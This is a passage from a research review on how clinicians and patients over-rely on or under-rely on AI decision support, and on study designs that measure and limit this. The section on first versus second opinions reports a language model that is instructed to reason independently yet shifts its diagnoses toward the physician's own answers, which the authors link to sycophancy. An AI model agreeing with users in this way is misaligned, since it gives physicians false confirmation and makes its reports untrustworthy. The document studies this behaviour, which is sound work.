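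Lay people also struggle to recognise bad advice in a well-written answer. When 300 lay people rated answers to medical questions, they could not reliably tell a language model's answers from doctors'. They rated the model's inaccurate answers about as trustworthy as the doctors', and many said they would follow the inaccurate advice. These were only stated intentions, but they are consistent with the losses in the skin-lesion experiment.

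These participants judged photographs, fictional cases or written answers, and their mistakes had no consequences for them. None were patients in a trial of a clinical tool. A patient with a real lump has more reason to get a second opinion, but may also be frightened and welcome a clear answer.

### Advice that arrives through a clinician

In one study, 300 people rated written answers and trusted an AI model's accurate answers more when researchers attributed them to a doctor. Clinicians may therefore make a tool's recommendation more persuasive by passing it on, whether or not it is right.

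Suppose a tool recommends the wrong treatment for 100 participants. Their clinicians notice the mistake in 60 cases and relay the recommendation in the other 40. If 90% of participants accept what their clinician recommends, 36 receive the wrong treatment. A questionnaire about trust in AI might not identify any of them, because they trusted their clinician rather than the tool.

The emergency-call trial shows that a person may have little opportunity to question such advice. As Hildt describes, the program listened to the call without speaking to the caller, and a dispatcher who suspected a cardiac arrest gave instructions for immediate resuscitation. If the dispatcher had believed a false alert, the caller would have started chest compressions on someone who did not need them, without stopping to ask where the instruction came from.

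Patients tend to see the clinician as their protection against the software. *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care* (2025) cites UK research in which most patients expected doctors to keep the final say and guard them from harm. Patients get less protection than they expect when the clinician over-relies on the tool or when a protocol requires the clinician to accept the tool's output. Participants may not know that a tool is being used. JMIR's *Decoding informed consent* reports that 66 of 114 consent documents from AI trials did not disclose the type of AI or its intended role.

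### Rankings and the patient's values

A tool can also mislead participants even when all its facts are right. McDougall's *Computer knows best?* (2019) discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that sorted cancer treatments into recommended, possible and not recommended, and ranked them by how long patients survived. McDougall argues that such a ranking contains a hidden value judgement that a longer life matters most. Patients who don't share that judgement may end up with a treatment that suits the system's goal better than their own. Other writers call this AI paternalism or algorithmic paternalism.

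For example, a patient might choose between two treatments. The patient values each month of life on a scale where 1 means full health and 0 means a state no better than death.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Average survival | 30 months | 24 months |
| Value of each month to this patient | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Survival adjusted for quality of life | 15 months | 18 months |
| Rank by survival | 1 | 2 |
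| Rank by this patient's values | 2 | 1 |

On these averages, A is the better choice for anyone who values a month on A at more than 80% of a month on B. This patient values it at only two-thirds. Another patient, who hopes to live to see a grandchild born in 27 months, might choose A however unpleasant it is. The tool cannot infer these preferences from survival figures.

A clinician who checked the tool's figures would find no errors. *Owning Decisions*, a paper on responsibility for AI-assisted decisions, makes this point by separating disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. The problem can also distort research on reliance, because researchers who treated the survival ranking as the correct answer would count this patient's choice of B as under-reliance.

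The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, quoted by DataEthics, replies that respect for autonomy requires involving patients in decisions but not in producing evidence-based advice. On this view, a patient can hear that option A offers six more months and still choose option B.

The reply works for a tool that only estimates outcomes. But ranking A first requires judging that six extra months outweigh the difference in quality of life, and that judgement does not follow from the survival data. A patient who sees the ranking first may also treat A as the default and need a reason to choose something else. In *Ethics of medical AI*, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela themselves accept that Watson supports a decision partly by proposing an answer, so its influence can range from very little to full control.

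High agreement between doctors and the tool would not show that the doctors defer to it. A 2017 study by Suwanvecho and colleagues, which Di Nucci and colleagues quote, found that Watson agreed with oncologists in 83% of cases. Agreement meant that the oncologists' choice was among the treatments Watson either recommended or listed for consideration. If Watson recommended A and listed B for consideration, an oncologist who chose either one counted as agreeing.

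Another objection is that clinicians already impose their own values, so the tool may only replace one bias with another. McDougall accepts that doctors often fail to involve patients properly. A written ranking rule also has the advantage that anyone who can see it can criticise it, whereas a doctor may not notice their own preference for aggressive treatment. But doctors differ, so a patient who seeks a second opinion may find a doctor with other priorities. If every hospital in a trial uses the same tool, both doctors may start from the same ranking.

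Researchers could measure whether the tool makes matters worse. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest using value-congruence, a measure from research on patient decision aids. It shows how well patients' choices match what they say is important to them. Suppose that after a full discussion, 60 of 100 patients would prefer treatment A and 40 would prefer treatment B, but all 100 accept A because the tool ranks it first. In that case, 60% receive the treatment that fits their values. The tool has done harm if doctors achieve 75% without it, and has helped if they achieve 50%.

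A tool could also rank treatments by each patient's priorities, which McDougall calls value-flexible design. In the example, it would ask the patient to compare a month on each treatment and then rank B first. This answers the objection to a single fixed goal, and it could prompt a conversation that would not otherwise happen. But people who have never had either treatment may struggle to answer, and their priorities may change as the illness progresses. A ranking presented as the patient's own preference might also be harder to reject than one presented as the computer's.

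In a trial, researchers would have to decide whether the protocol allows different recommendations for participants with the same disease. They could still compare the flexible tool with usual care, but survival alone would be a poor measure of success, because a tool that correctly recommended B to patients who wanted it would shorten their average survival.

### Mistaking research for treatment

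Patients who join a study may defer for reasons that the experiments with lay people could not capture. One is the therapeutic misconception, in which participants mistake research for care designed around their needs. According to *Expression of therapeutic misconception amongst Egyptians*, Appelbaum and colleagues first reported it in 1982 after interviewing psychiatric patients in clinical trials. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* explains that such participants overlook how trials often assign treatment at random, limit doses and restrict additional treatments, all of which make it harder to tailor care to the individual.

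Decision support makes this mistake harder to recognise. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* argues that assigning more participants to whichever treatment has done better so far still does not fit treatment to the individual's clinical needs, although some researchers hoped it would bring trials closer to what participants imagine. An AI tool may fit treatment to those needs by basing its recommendation on the participant's own scans and test results. A participant who correctly sees this advice as personal may still misunderstand the study. Researchers may have decided at random whether the doctor would see the recommendation, and they are testing whether following it helps.

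A participant can understand all this and still believe that a tool being tested must already be known to work. This is closer to therapeutic misestimation, which *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* describes as greatly overrating the benefits of taking part or underrating the risks. The belief is understandable, since researchers usually have some promising results before they involve patients. But someone who knew only the emergency-call program's results on recorded calls would have expected too much of its live alerts.

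How much an error in estimating a risk matters depends on its size and on the person it affects. The paper's example is a professional violinist who badly underestimates the chance that a trial drug will damage the nerves in their fingertips. A tool that ranked drugs only by survival would not account for that risk, so a violinist who trusted the ranking could also underestimate it.

Participants also depend on the people treating them. *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, a paper on mental health chatbots, notes that patients recruited by their own clinician are often convinced that the clinician would only suggest a study that benefits them. They may take the invitation as an endorsement of the tool. Some may doubt the tool's recommendation but accept it because they will still need care from the same team, so their acceptance is poor evidence that they trust the tool.

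The need for consent could leave a trial with patients who are more willing to follow AI advice than patients in general, because those who dislike AI can refuse to join. The trial might then overestimate how often patients will accept the tool's recommendations in ordinary care, and miss the people most likely to reject good advice.

Evidence is hard to find on how much any of this changes what participants in AI trials do. The experiments with lay people measured responses to AI but did not test the effects of illness or dependence on a doctor. Researchers could measure deference in a trial by asking participants which treatment they prefer before and after hearing the recommendation, whether they think it came from a person or a computer, and how often they expect the tool to be right.

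## Changing when and how advice is shown

Researchers usually cannot change how experienced the clinicians in a study are or how many patients they see, but they can often decide when a tool's advice appears and what appears with it. Explanations, the most familiar addition, tend to make people follow advice whether it is right or wrong. Other remedies are meant to interrupt a particular step between seeing wrong advice and acting on it. Asking clinicians to decide before they see the advice stops it from becoming their first hypothesis. A warning beside a doubtful recommendation gives them a reason to check it, and withholding the recommendation prevents them from simply accepting it.

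### Deciding before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which are ways of making people think before they accept advice. One asked people for their own answer before showing the AI's. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants were members of the public recruited online. They looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, and it picked the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the scored questions.

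| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with a forcing step, so the extra thought may have kept them from using some good advice. People also liked the forcing versions less. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over making them wait briefly.

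Physicians who decide before seeing advice can still give up right answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians' over-reliance rate was about 35% and their under-reliance rate about 36%. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues also decided first, but they mostly kept their own answers, right or wrong.

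Clinicians can also find it hard to abandon a first answer. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that specialists who began with a wrong diagnosis corrected it in only 35 to 47% of cases after seeing the AI's output, although the AI may also have been wrong in some of those cases. Specialists who worked with the AI from the start did about as well as those who made a diagnosis before seeing its output.

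Deciding before seeing the advice may also protect trainees from never-skilling, the failure to develop a skill in the first place. Nguyen argues this in *Don't let AI steal your first thought*, an opinion piece without data. The benefit would take years to appear, so a one-hour experiment could not detect it.

Some tools leave no obvious point at which to ask clinicians for their own answer before showing them advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based system that made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information and forming hypotheses. Making them commit to a diagnosis that early could anchor them on their own guess.

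### AI as the first or second opinion

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared showing physicians advice before and after they gave their own answers, using a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the model. Both groups could also see a table in which the model compared the two sets of diagnoses and criticised each one.

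Physicians scored an average of 85% when they saw the AI's opinion before forming their own and 82% when they saw it afterward. That difference could be due to chance, and the trial had too few cases to reliably detect a gap smaller than about ten points. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion, and the model alone scored 87%. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score closest to patient care.

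Deciding first also took longer. Among physicians who followed the procedure, a case took an average of 723 seconds, compared with 631 when the AI's advice came first. An extra minute and a half per case is small in a one-hour study but would add up over a day of appointments.

The trial does not show that seeing advice first is safe. The researchers did not deliberately add errors to the AI's advice, and the model generally outperformed unaided physicians, so physicians who followed its advice usually did better. Even so, in the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases and rose in 36% after physicians saw the AI's opinion.

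Everett and colleagues also found signs that the model's answers had shifted towards the physician's. The model had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. Yet in 14 of 29 cases from the second-opinion group, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. When the model had written its list without seeing the physician's diagnoses, all three appeared in only one of 29. For next steps, the corresponding figures were 15 and seven.

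The researchers connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from only two of the six fictional patients, and the researchers looked for the pattern after noticing it in the transcripts. The model may also have listed some of the physicians' ideas to discuss them.

If the effect is real, it undermines the purpose of a second opinion. A physician who wrongly suspects pneumonia may see pneumonia on the model's list and take this as confirmation, when the model listed it because the physician had suggested it. Measures based on disagreement would not detect the problem. A fairly simple remedy is to have the software run the model on the case in a separate session, before anyone enters the physician's answer, and reveal the result later.

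### Offering several options

A single recommendation is easy to accept without thinking, so a tool could instead list several reasonable treatments for the physician to choose from. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 228 US critical care physicians. For each fictional patient, the physicians chose from 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had already rated every combination, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

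| Advice shown | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The researchers had chosen complex cases, in which the AI often gave poor advice. They expected the lists of options to protect physicians from the poor advice, but physicians did best with the single recommendation. Their advantage was statistically significant when compared with physicians who saw options to avoid, but not when compared with unaided physicians.

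Physicians who saw a poor recommendation often changed part of it, for example by accepting the fluids but adjusting the drugs. These partial changes led to much better decisions than larger departures from the AI's plan. Physicians who saw several options tended to pick one from the list, whether the list was good or poor. When the AI listed a good treatment among the options to avoid, physicians chose that treatment less often, so advice about what to avoid can also lead to over-reliance.

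Sivaraman and colleagues think that showing physicians one simple recommendation left them more attention for the patient. Some of the physicians' comments support this, but few addressed it. The single recommendation did not eliminate over-reliance. Physicians moved towards the exact treatment recommended about as much when it was poor as when it was good.

### Accuracy figures and colour-coded ratings

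A tool can also warn the clinician about a particular recommendation. Qazi and colleagues tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians each assessed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the patients.

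One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a percentage rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models supplied the rating, and the average of their scores determined the light's colour. According to the trial's registration, the light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's stated accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange otherwise.

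Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could be anywhere from slight to large. In the group's earlier trial, planted errors had lowered scores by 14 points, so the cues may have prevented roughly half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the trials used different models and physicians.

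The average score also does not show how the cues helped. Physicians may have caught more errors, accepted more good advice, or caught many more errors while rejecting some good advice. An orange light could make physicians doubt a correct recommendation, and many correct recommendations may have received one because green required a perfect rating.

Every physician in the treatment group saw both cues, so the trial cannot show which one worked. The accuracy figure is the same for every patient, so it can make physicians more cautious in general but cannot direct them to a particular mistake. The traffic light can direct them to one, but it requires three more model assessments for every recommendation. If the accuracy figure produced the whole benefit, a hospital could leave out the traffic light and avoid those extra assessments.

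A different design could have separated the effects of the two cues with the same 72 physicians. Of four groups of 18, one would see the accuracy figure, one the traffic light, one both and one neither. For each cue, 36 physicians would see it and 36 would not, so the researchers could still compare 36 with 36. They would need a larger trial to tell reliably whether one cue works better when the other is also shown.

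The traffic light also depends on the rating models making different mistakes. Suppose each of the three misses 20% of wrong recommendations. If they do so independently, all three will miss only 0.8% of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but if they always miss the same ones, the figure is 20%. When all three miss a wrong recommendation, the physician sees a reassuring colour beside it, which could be worse than seeing no colour.

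Models from different companies may share mistakes because they have learned from much of the same text. The registration for this trial also lists GPT-5.1, the model behind the advice, as one of the three models due to rate it, alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Planted errors may hide this weakness. The researchers inserted mistakes that ChatGPT had not made, so GPT-5.1 had a fair chance of detecting them. It would be more likely to approve a mistake that came from incorrect information it had learned. The trial is good evidence that a mostly accurate warning helps physicians, but weaker evidence that these three models would provide one in practice.

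### Withholding doubtful advice

A tool can hide doubtful advice instead of marking it, and ask clinicians to decide for themselves. Computer scientists call this selective prediction. They often evaluate it by assuming that clinicians who see no prediction will perform as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

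The clinicians treated fictional patients, based on real ones, who were struggling to breathe. Each could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. An AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. After three cases without AI, 125 clinicians saw all its predictions for six more. The other 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of all the wrong predictions and a few right ones.

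The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or was one of those few right ones:

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Gave a treatment the patient did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but it did not reduce missed treatments. Of every 100 patients who needed a treatment, about 11 more went without it than when clinicians had no AI. Diagnoses followed a similar pattern.

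Clinicians seem to have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this. Breast screening readers made similar omission errors when they missed cancers the AI had not marked. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily. A clinician who sees "heart failure: likely" may settle on that diagnosis and forget to consider pneumonia.

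Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support in their practice, but by only two points among those who had. Experience may teach clinicians what a withheld prediction means. But the comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians.

Hiding all of the AI's output for a patient might avoid the problem, because no visible prediction would draw attention away from the hidden ones. An earlier experiment on wildlife conservation withheld the AI's whole output and found that this reduced the harm from wrong predictions. In medicine, it would also keep clinicians from seeing any correct predictions for the same patient.

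Choosing which predictions to withhold would be harder in clinical use. The researchers chose them using the patients' known diagnoses, and only 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A real tool has to rely on estimates of its own uncertainty, so it will show some wrong predictions made with high confidence and withhold more correct ones. The benefit would therefore probably be smaller than in this experiment.

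### Accuracy on similar cases

A tool's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work for a patient who differs from most of the people it was tested on. A more specific figure might help, such as how often the tool was right for earlier patients of the same age with the same illnesses. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) recommends such figures for physicians, citing a study of 272 people.

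The original report, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), describes a non-medical task done by US adults recruited online, not physicians. They guessed from census data whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants made 40 scored guesses and learned after each one whether they were right. The AI was right for 32 of the 40.

| What participants saw | Average score |
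|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Participants who saw the AI's accuracy for similar people did significantly better than those without AI, but participants who saw only its overall accuracy did not. Showing accuracy for similar people had no clear advantage over showing the prediction alone, since a gap of 2.5 points between groups of this size could easily be due to chance. Participants would have scored 80% by always following the AI, so even those who saw its accuracy for similar people gained little from their own judgement. Showing the AI's ordinary confidence score worked at least as well as showing its accuracy for similar people.

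The similar-case figure mainly made people more likely to follow correct advice. Their odds of doing so more than doubled compared with seeing only the prediction. When the prediction was wrong, a low figure reduced the odds of following it by about 45%, but a misleadingly high one increased them by almost 90%.

When the AI was "wrong but confident", people who saw the figure followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction. They followed it somewhat less often than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference was not statistically significant. These results contradict the claim in *Beyond Confidence Scores* that the figure was especially valuable in such cases.

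If showing overall accuracy alone did little to help these participants, the traffic light in the nudge trial may have helped the physicians more than the accuracy figure did. This is only a guess, because the people and tasks in the two studies were so different.

A new clinical tool may have been used on too few patients to give a useful estimate of its accuracy for patients similar to the current one. If it was right for 16 of 20 similar patients, its accuracy for such patients could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If it was right for 160 of 200, the range would be 74% to 85%. Both results would appear as 80%, so the display should include the number of patients. Someone also has to decide which patients count as similar, and a trial in a new hospital may begin with none from that hospital.

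### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Time for the clinician | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first or another forcing step | Lower in lay people | Possibly higher | From 30 seconds to about 90 seconds per case | Lay people and physicians |
| Several options | No lower | Unclear | More to read | Physicians |
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Probably lower | Unclear | A brief cue to read | Physicians |
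| Withholding advice | Fewer unneeded treatments, but no fewer missed ones | Some right advice never appears | No added step, but the clinician gets less help | Clinicians |
| Accuracy on similar cases | Lower or higher, depending on the figure | Lower | One more figure to read | Lay people |

The best choice depends on whether clinicians more often reject good advice or follow bad advice. Those who reject most good advice, as the dermatologists did, would gain little from another forcing step and might benefit more from a figure that shows when the tool is reliable. For clinicians who follow a tool too readily, a warning on individual recommendations has the most direct support, though from only one trial. Withholding advice suits conditions where an unneeded treatment is worse than a missed one. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment may be worse, because a delay in treating a severe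 infection can be dangerous.

All of these experiments used fictional or simplified tasks. Evidence from real care is scarce, but in one trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, specialists received a report from a language model before the consultation. If early advice strongly anchors physicians, their notes should have differed from those of colleagues who received no report. The notes did not differ significantly in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment, and a program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance.

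This is some evidence that physicians were not copying the reports wholesale, but it is weak evidence about over-reliance, which concerns only the reports that were wrong. If 5% of reports contained a serious mistake and physicians adopted half of those mistakes, only 2.5% of the notes would be affected, and a comparison of all the notes could easily miss the effect.

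## Study designs that measure and limit over-reliance

A new tool should pass several tests before clinicians use it freely. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review, recommends six stages: developing the model on past data, checking it on data from other places and times, running it silently on live patients, studying how clinicians use it on a small scale, running a randomised trial, and monitoring it after release. Clinicians don't see the tool's advice until the fourth stage. To learn sooner how clinicians will respond to its mistakes, researchers can add a simulation in which some of the advice is deliberately wrong.

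| Stage | Who sees the advice | What it can reveal about reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Researchers only | How often wrong advice could mislead clinicians |
| Simulation | Clinicians judging fictional or past cases | How often they follow wrong advice |
| Small supervised study | A few clinicians treating patients | How they use the tool in practice |
| Randomised trial | Clinicians in one group | Whether having the tool changes patients' outcomes |

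### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the tool analyses live patient data, but the people treating the patients do not see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which had a blockage that would need surgery. On past images the model had an AUC of 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On live patients its AUC was 0.50, and it classified all 523 kidneys as obstructed, including 387 that were not.

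The main cause was the image format. The model had been trained on JPEG files, and many of the new images had not gone through the same processing. Once the researchers saved them as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85, and a retrained model reached at least 0.91 in a second silent trial. If clinicians had seen the first version's output, they would have received a warning about every child. Some might have ordered needless invasive tests, while others might have started ignoring the tool and continued after it was fixed.

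Clinicians in a silent trial do not see the tool's advice, so the trial cannot measure over-reliance. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a 2026 study that hid a tool's output from radiologists, describes the absence of automation bias as a safety advantage. A silent trial can still measure how much damage over-reliance could do. Researchers compare the clinicians' decisions and the tool's hidden advice with the correct diagnosis, and count the patients for whom only the clinician was right. If there are 40 such patients in every 1,000, wrong advice could overturn about 40 correct decisions.

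Measuring over-reliance requires a correct diagnosis that does not depend on the clinicians' own decisions. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery. That was reasonable for testing the model, but any unnecessary operation would have counted as a correct diagnosis, making clinicians look more accurate than they were.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 studies published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures such as the AUC, far fewer checked the tool's output against what was true of the patients in the clinic, and relatively few discussed how people would interact with the tool. No formal guidelines exist for silent trials. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that even a basic silent trial can estimate how many alerts clinicians will receive.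 Such a trial also gives researchers real mistakes made by the tool to use in a simulation.

### Comparison arms in a simulation

The most informative simulation gives clinicians the same cases under four conditions: no advice, correct AI advice, wrong AI advice, and the same wrong advice attributed to a colleague.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Correct AI advice and no advice | The benefit of correct advice |
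| Wrong AI advice and no advice | The harm of wrong advice |
| Correct and wrong AI advice | The benefit and the harm added together |
| Wrong advice from an AI and from a colleague | Any extra harm from believing that a machine gave the advice |

The trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan made only the third comparison. The fourth requires the AI's advice and the colleague's to have identical wording and layout. If one appears as a percentage and the other as a sentence, researchers cannot tell whether clinicians responded to the source or the format.

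Advice can also help simply by supplying information. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, separated this effect from the other effects of advice. Each of 250 physicians wrote treatment plans for nine cases: three unaided, three with retrieved reference material, and three with an AI system that used the same knowledge base. An expert panel had set out what a good plan for each case should contain. On a scale from 0 to 100, the plans scored 53.4, 61.1 and 66.3 respectively. Plans written with the AI system therefore scored 12.9 points higher than unaided plans, but only 5.2 points higher than plans written with the reference material. The researchers planted no errors, so the study provides little evidence about over-reliance, but a similar reference-material arm could show whether clinicians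 catch more wrong advice when they can check it.

Because every physician worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between physicians largely cancelled out. The four-arm simulation could likewise have each physician work under all four conditions. If 40 physicians each judged eight cases, two under each condition, the researchers would have 80 decisions per condition. However, a physician who spots one planted error may distrust the advice in every later case. Varying the order spreads this suspicion across the conditions without removing it, so the researchers should also analyse each physician's first case separately.

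Clinicians can also judge the same cases twice, once with AI and once without. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists did this with mammograms, leaving six weeks between readings to reduce the chance that they would remember the cases. Half of the clinicians should start with the AI, so that practice does not favour one condition.

Planting more errors in a tool's advice lets researchers measure over-reliance with fewer cases. If 25 doctors each see three planted errors in six cases, as in the trial plan *Trust or Verify?* (2025), researchers get 75 decisions after wrong advice from only 150 cases. At a realistic error rate of 5%, they would need 1,500 cases on average. But doctors who see mistakes in half of their cases may become more watchful than they would be on a ward.

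### Why researchers cannot plant errors in real care

If researchers planted 100 dangerous errors in advice about real patients and clinicians followed 30 of them, 30 patients would receive treatment the researchers knew was wrong. A second clinician could catch each error before anyone acted on it, but the patients' safety would depend on that person never missing one. Warning the treating clinicians about the planted errors would reduce the danger but also change the behaviour under study.

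Researchers can collect a tool's real mistakes in a silent trial and later show those cases to clinicians in a simulation. This measures how clinicians respond to realistic errors, though not under the pressure of real care.

A randomised trial can better measure over-reliance by running the tool for every patient but showing clinicians its advice for only half of them. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, and reviewers who do not know which group a patient was in later find 50 wrong recommendations in each. Clinicians make the wrong decision for 10 of these 50 patients when the advice is hidden and for 22 of the 50 when they see it. Seeing the wrong advice therefore causes about 12 extra mistakes. The comparison is fair because the tool makes its recommendations before anyone's response can affect them, and the trial randomly selects which ones clinicians see.

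### Small supervised studies

Before a large trial, a few clinicians can use the tool on real patients while a senior colleague checks its advice. This can expose practical problems that a simulation misses, such as advice that arrives too late. Researchers can also ask clinicians, while they still remember, why they followed or rejected a recommendation. However, supervision may change clinicians' behaviour, because some will take more care when they are watched and others will take less when they know a colleague is checking.

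A small study provides little evidence of how often clinicians over-rely on the tool. With 100 patients and a 5% error rate, the tool would make about five wrong recommendations. If clinicians alone would have been right about four of those patients, and they follow wrong advice 30% of the time, then in about 24% of such studies they would follow none of the four wrong recommendations, and the study would find no over-reliance.

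### How many patients a trial needs

Even a fairly large trial may produce few chances to observe over-reliance. Suppose a tool with a 5% error rate advises on 1,000 patients, so that 50 of its recommendations are wrong. Clinicians alone would have been right about 40 of those patients, but they follow the wrong advice for 12. Their over-reliance rate, or rate of deference to wrong advice, is 30%, with an approximate 95% interval of:

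30% ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40) = 16% to 44%

The trial has 1,000 patients, but the estimate depends on 12 decisions out of 40. Clinicians might be giving up one right answer in six or more than two in five. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many patients:

| Patients | Cases where only the clinician was right | Interval around a rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 16% to 44% |
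| 4,000 | 160 | 23% to 37% |
| 8,000 | 320 | 25% to 35% |

Testing a remedy is even harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20%, researchers would need about 290 such cases in each group, or roughly 14,500 patients in total. They would need even more patients if the tool were more accurate, because it would make fewer mistakes.

The same trial can measure under-reliance more precisely. If clinicians alone would have been right about 850 of the 1,000 patients, the tool would have been right about 140 of the other 150. An under-reliance rate of 50% among those 140 would have an interval of about 42% to 58%. Live trials of accurate tools will therefore tend to give firmer evidence about how often clinicians reject good advice than about how often they accept bad advice.

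These calculations assume that researchers know what each clinician would have decided alone. If they have to infer it from a group in which the advice stayed hidden, as in the earlier example, the estimate is less precise. Mistakes in 22 of 50 cases in one group and 10 of 50 in the other give a difference of 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 42.

Finding the wrong recommendations also takes work. If clinicians record a yes-or-no diagnosis before seeing the advice, experts can concentrate on the 180 disagreements (40 where only the clinician was right and 140 where only the tool was) instead of reviewing all 1,000 patients. They should still check a sample of the agreements, since the clinician and the tool may have made the same mistake.

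### Randomising patients, clinicians or sites

Randomising individual patients needs the fewest people and makes the groups most alike. *Appropriate use of blood cultures in the emergency department through machine learning* (van der Zaag, Bhagirath and colleagues, 2024) describes a Dutch trial in which a model predicts whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will be positive. The record system randomises each patient only after a doctor has ordered the test and the patient has consented, so the prediction cannot influence who enters the trial. Doctors see the prediction for one group, and the study team cancels the test in that group if the predicted chance of a positive result is below 5%.

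If a test is cancelled, researchers can't find out whether the prediction was wrong. They can check the model's predictions in the comparison group, where the laboratory still analyses every culture. In its earlier background test, the model could have avoided about 30% of cultures. At that rate, about 1,140 of the 3,792 patients planned for the group with predictions would have their cultures cancelled, and fewer than 57 of those cultures would have been positive if the model's probabilities are accurate.

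The weakness of this design is contamination, in which the tool affects the care of patients who are meant to go without it. This can happen when one doctor treats patients in both groups. If the doctor learns from the tool and applies the lesson to everyone, the groups become more alike and the tool looks less useful than it is. If relying on the tool makes the doctor less careful without it, the comparison group does worse and the tool looks more useful than it is.

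Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, avoided much of the contamination between trial groups by randomising clinicians. In 16 Kenyan clinics, 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, treated 9,691 patients. For the whole trial, 52 of the officers had a language model in the record system and 51 did not. Some contamination was still possible because officers from both groups worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases. A configuration error also briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the model.

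Randomising clinicians has a statistical cost, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Researchers allow for this with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × correlation between patients of the same clinician

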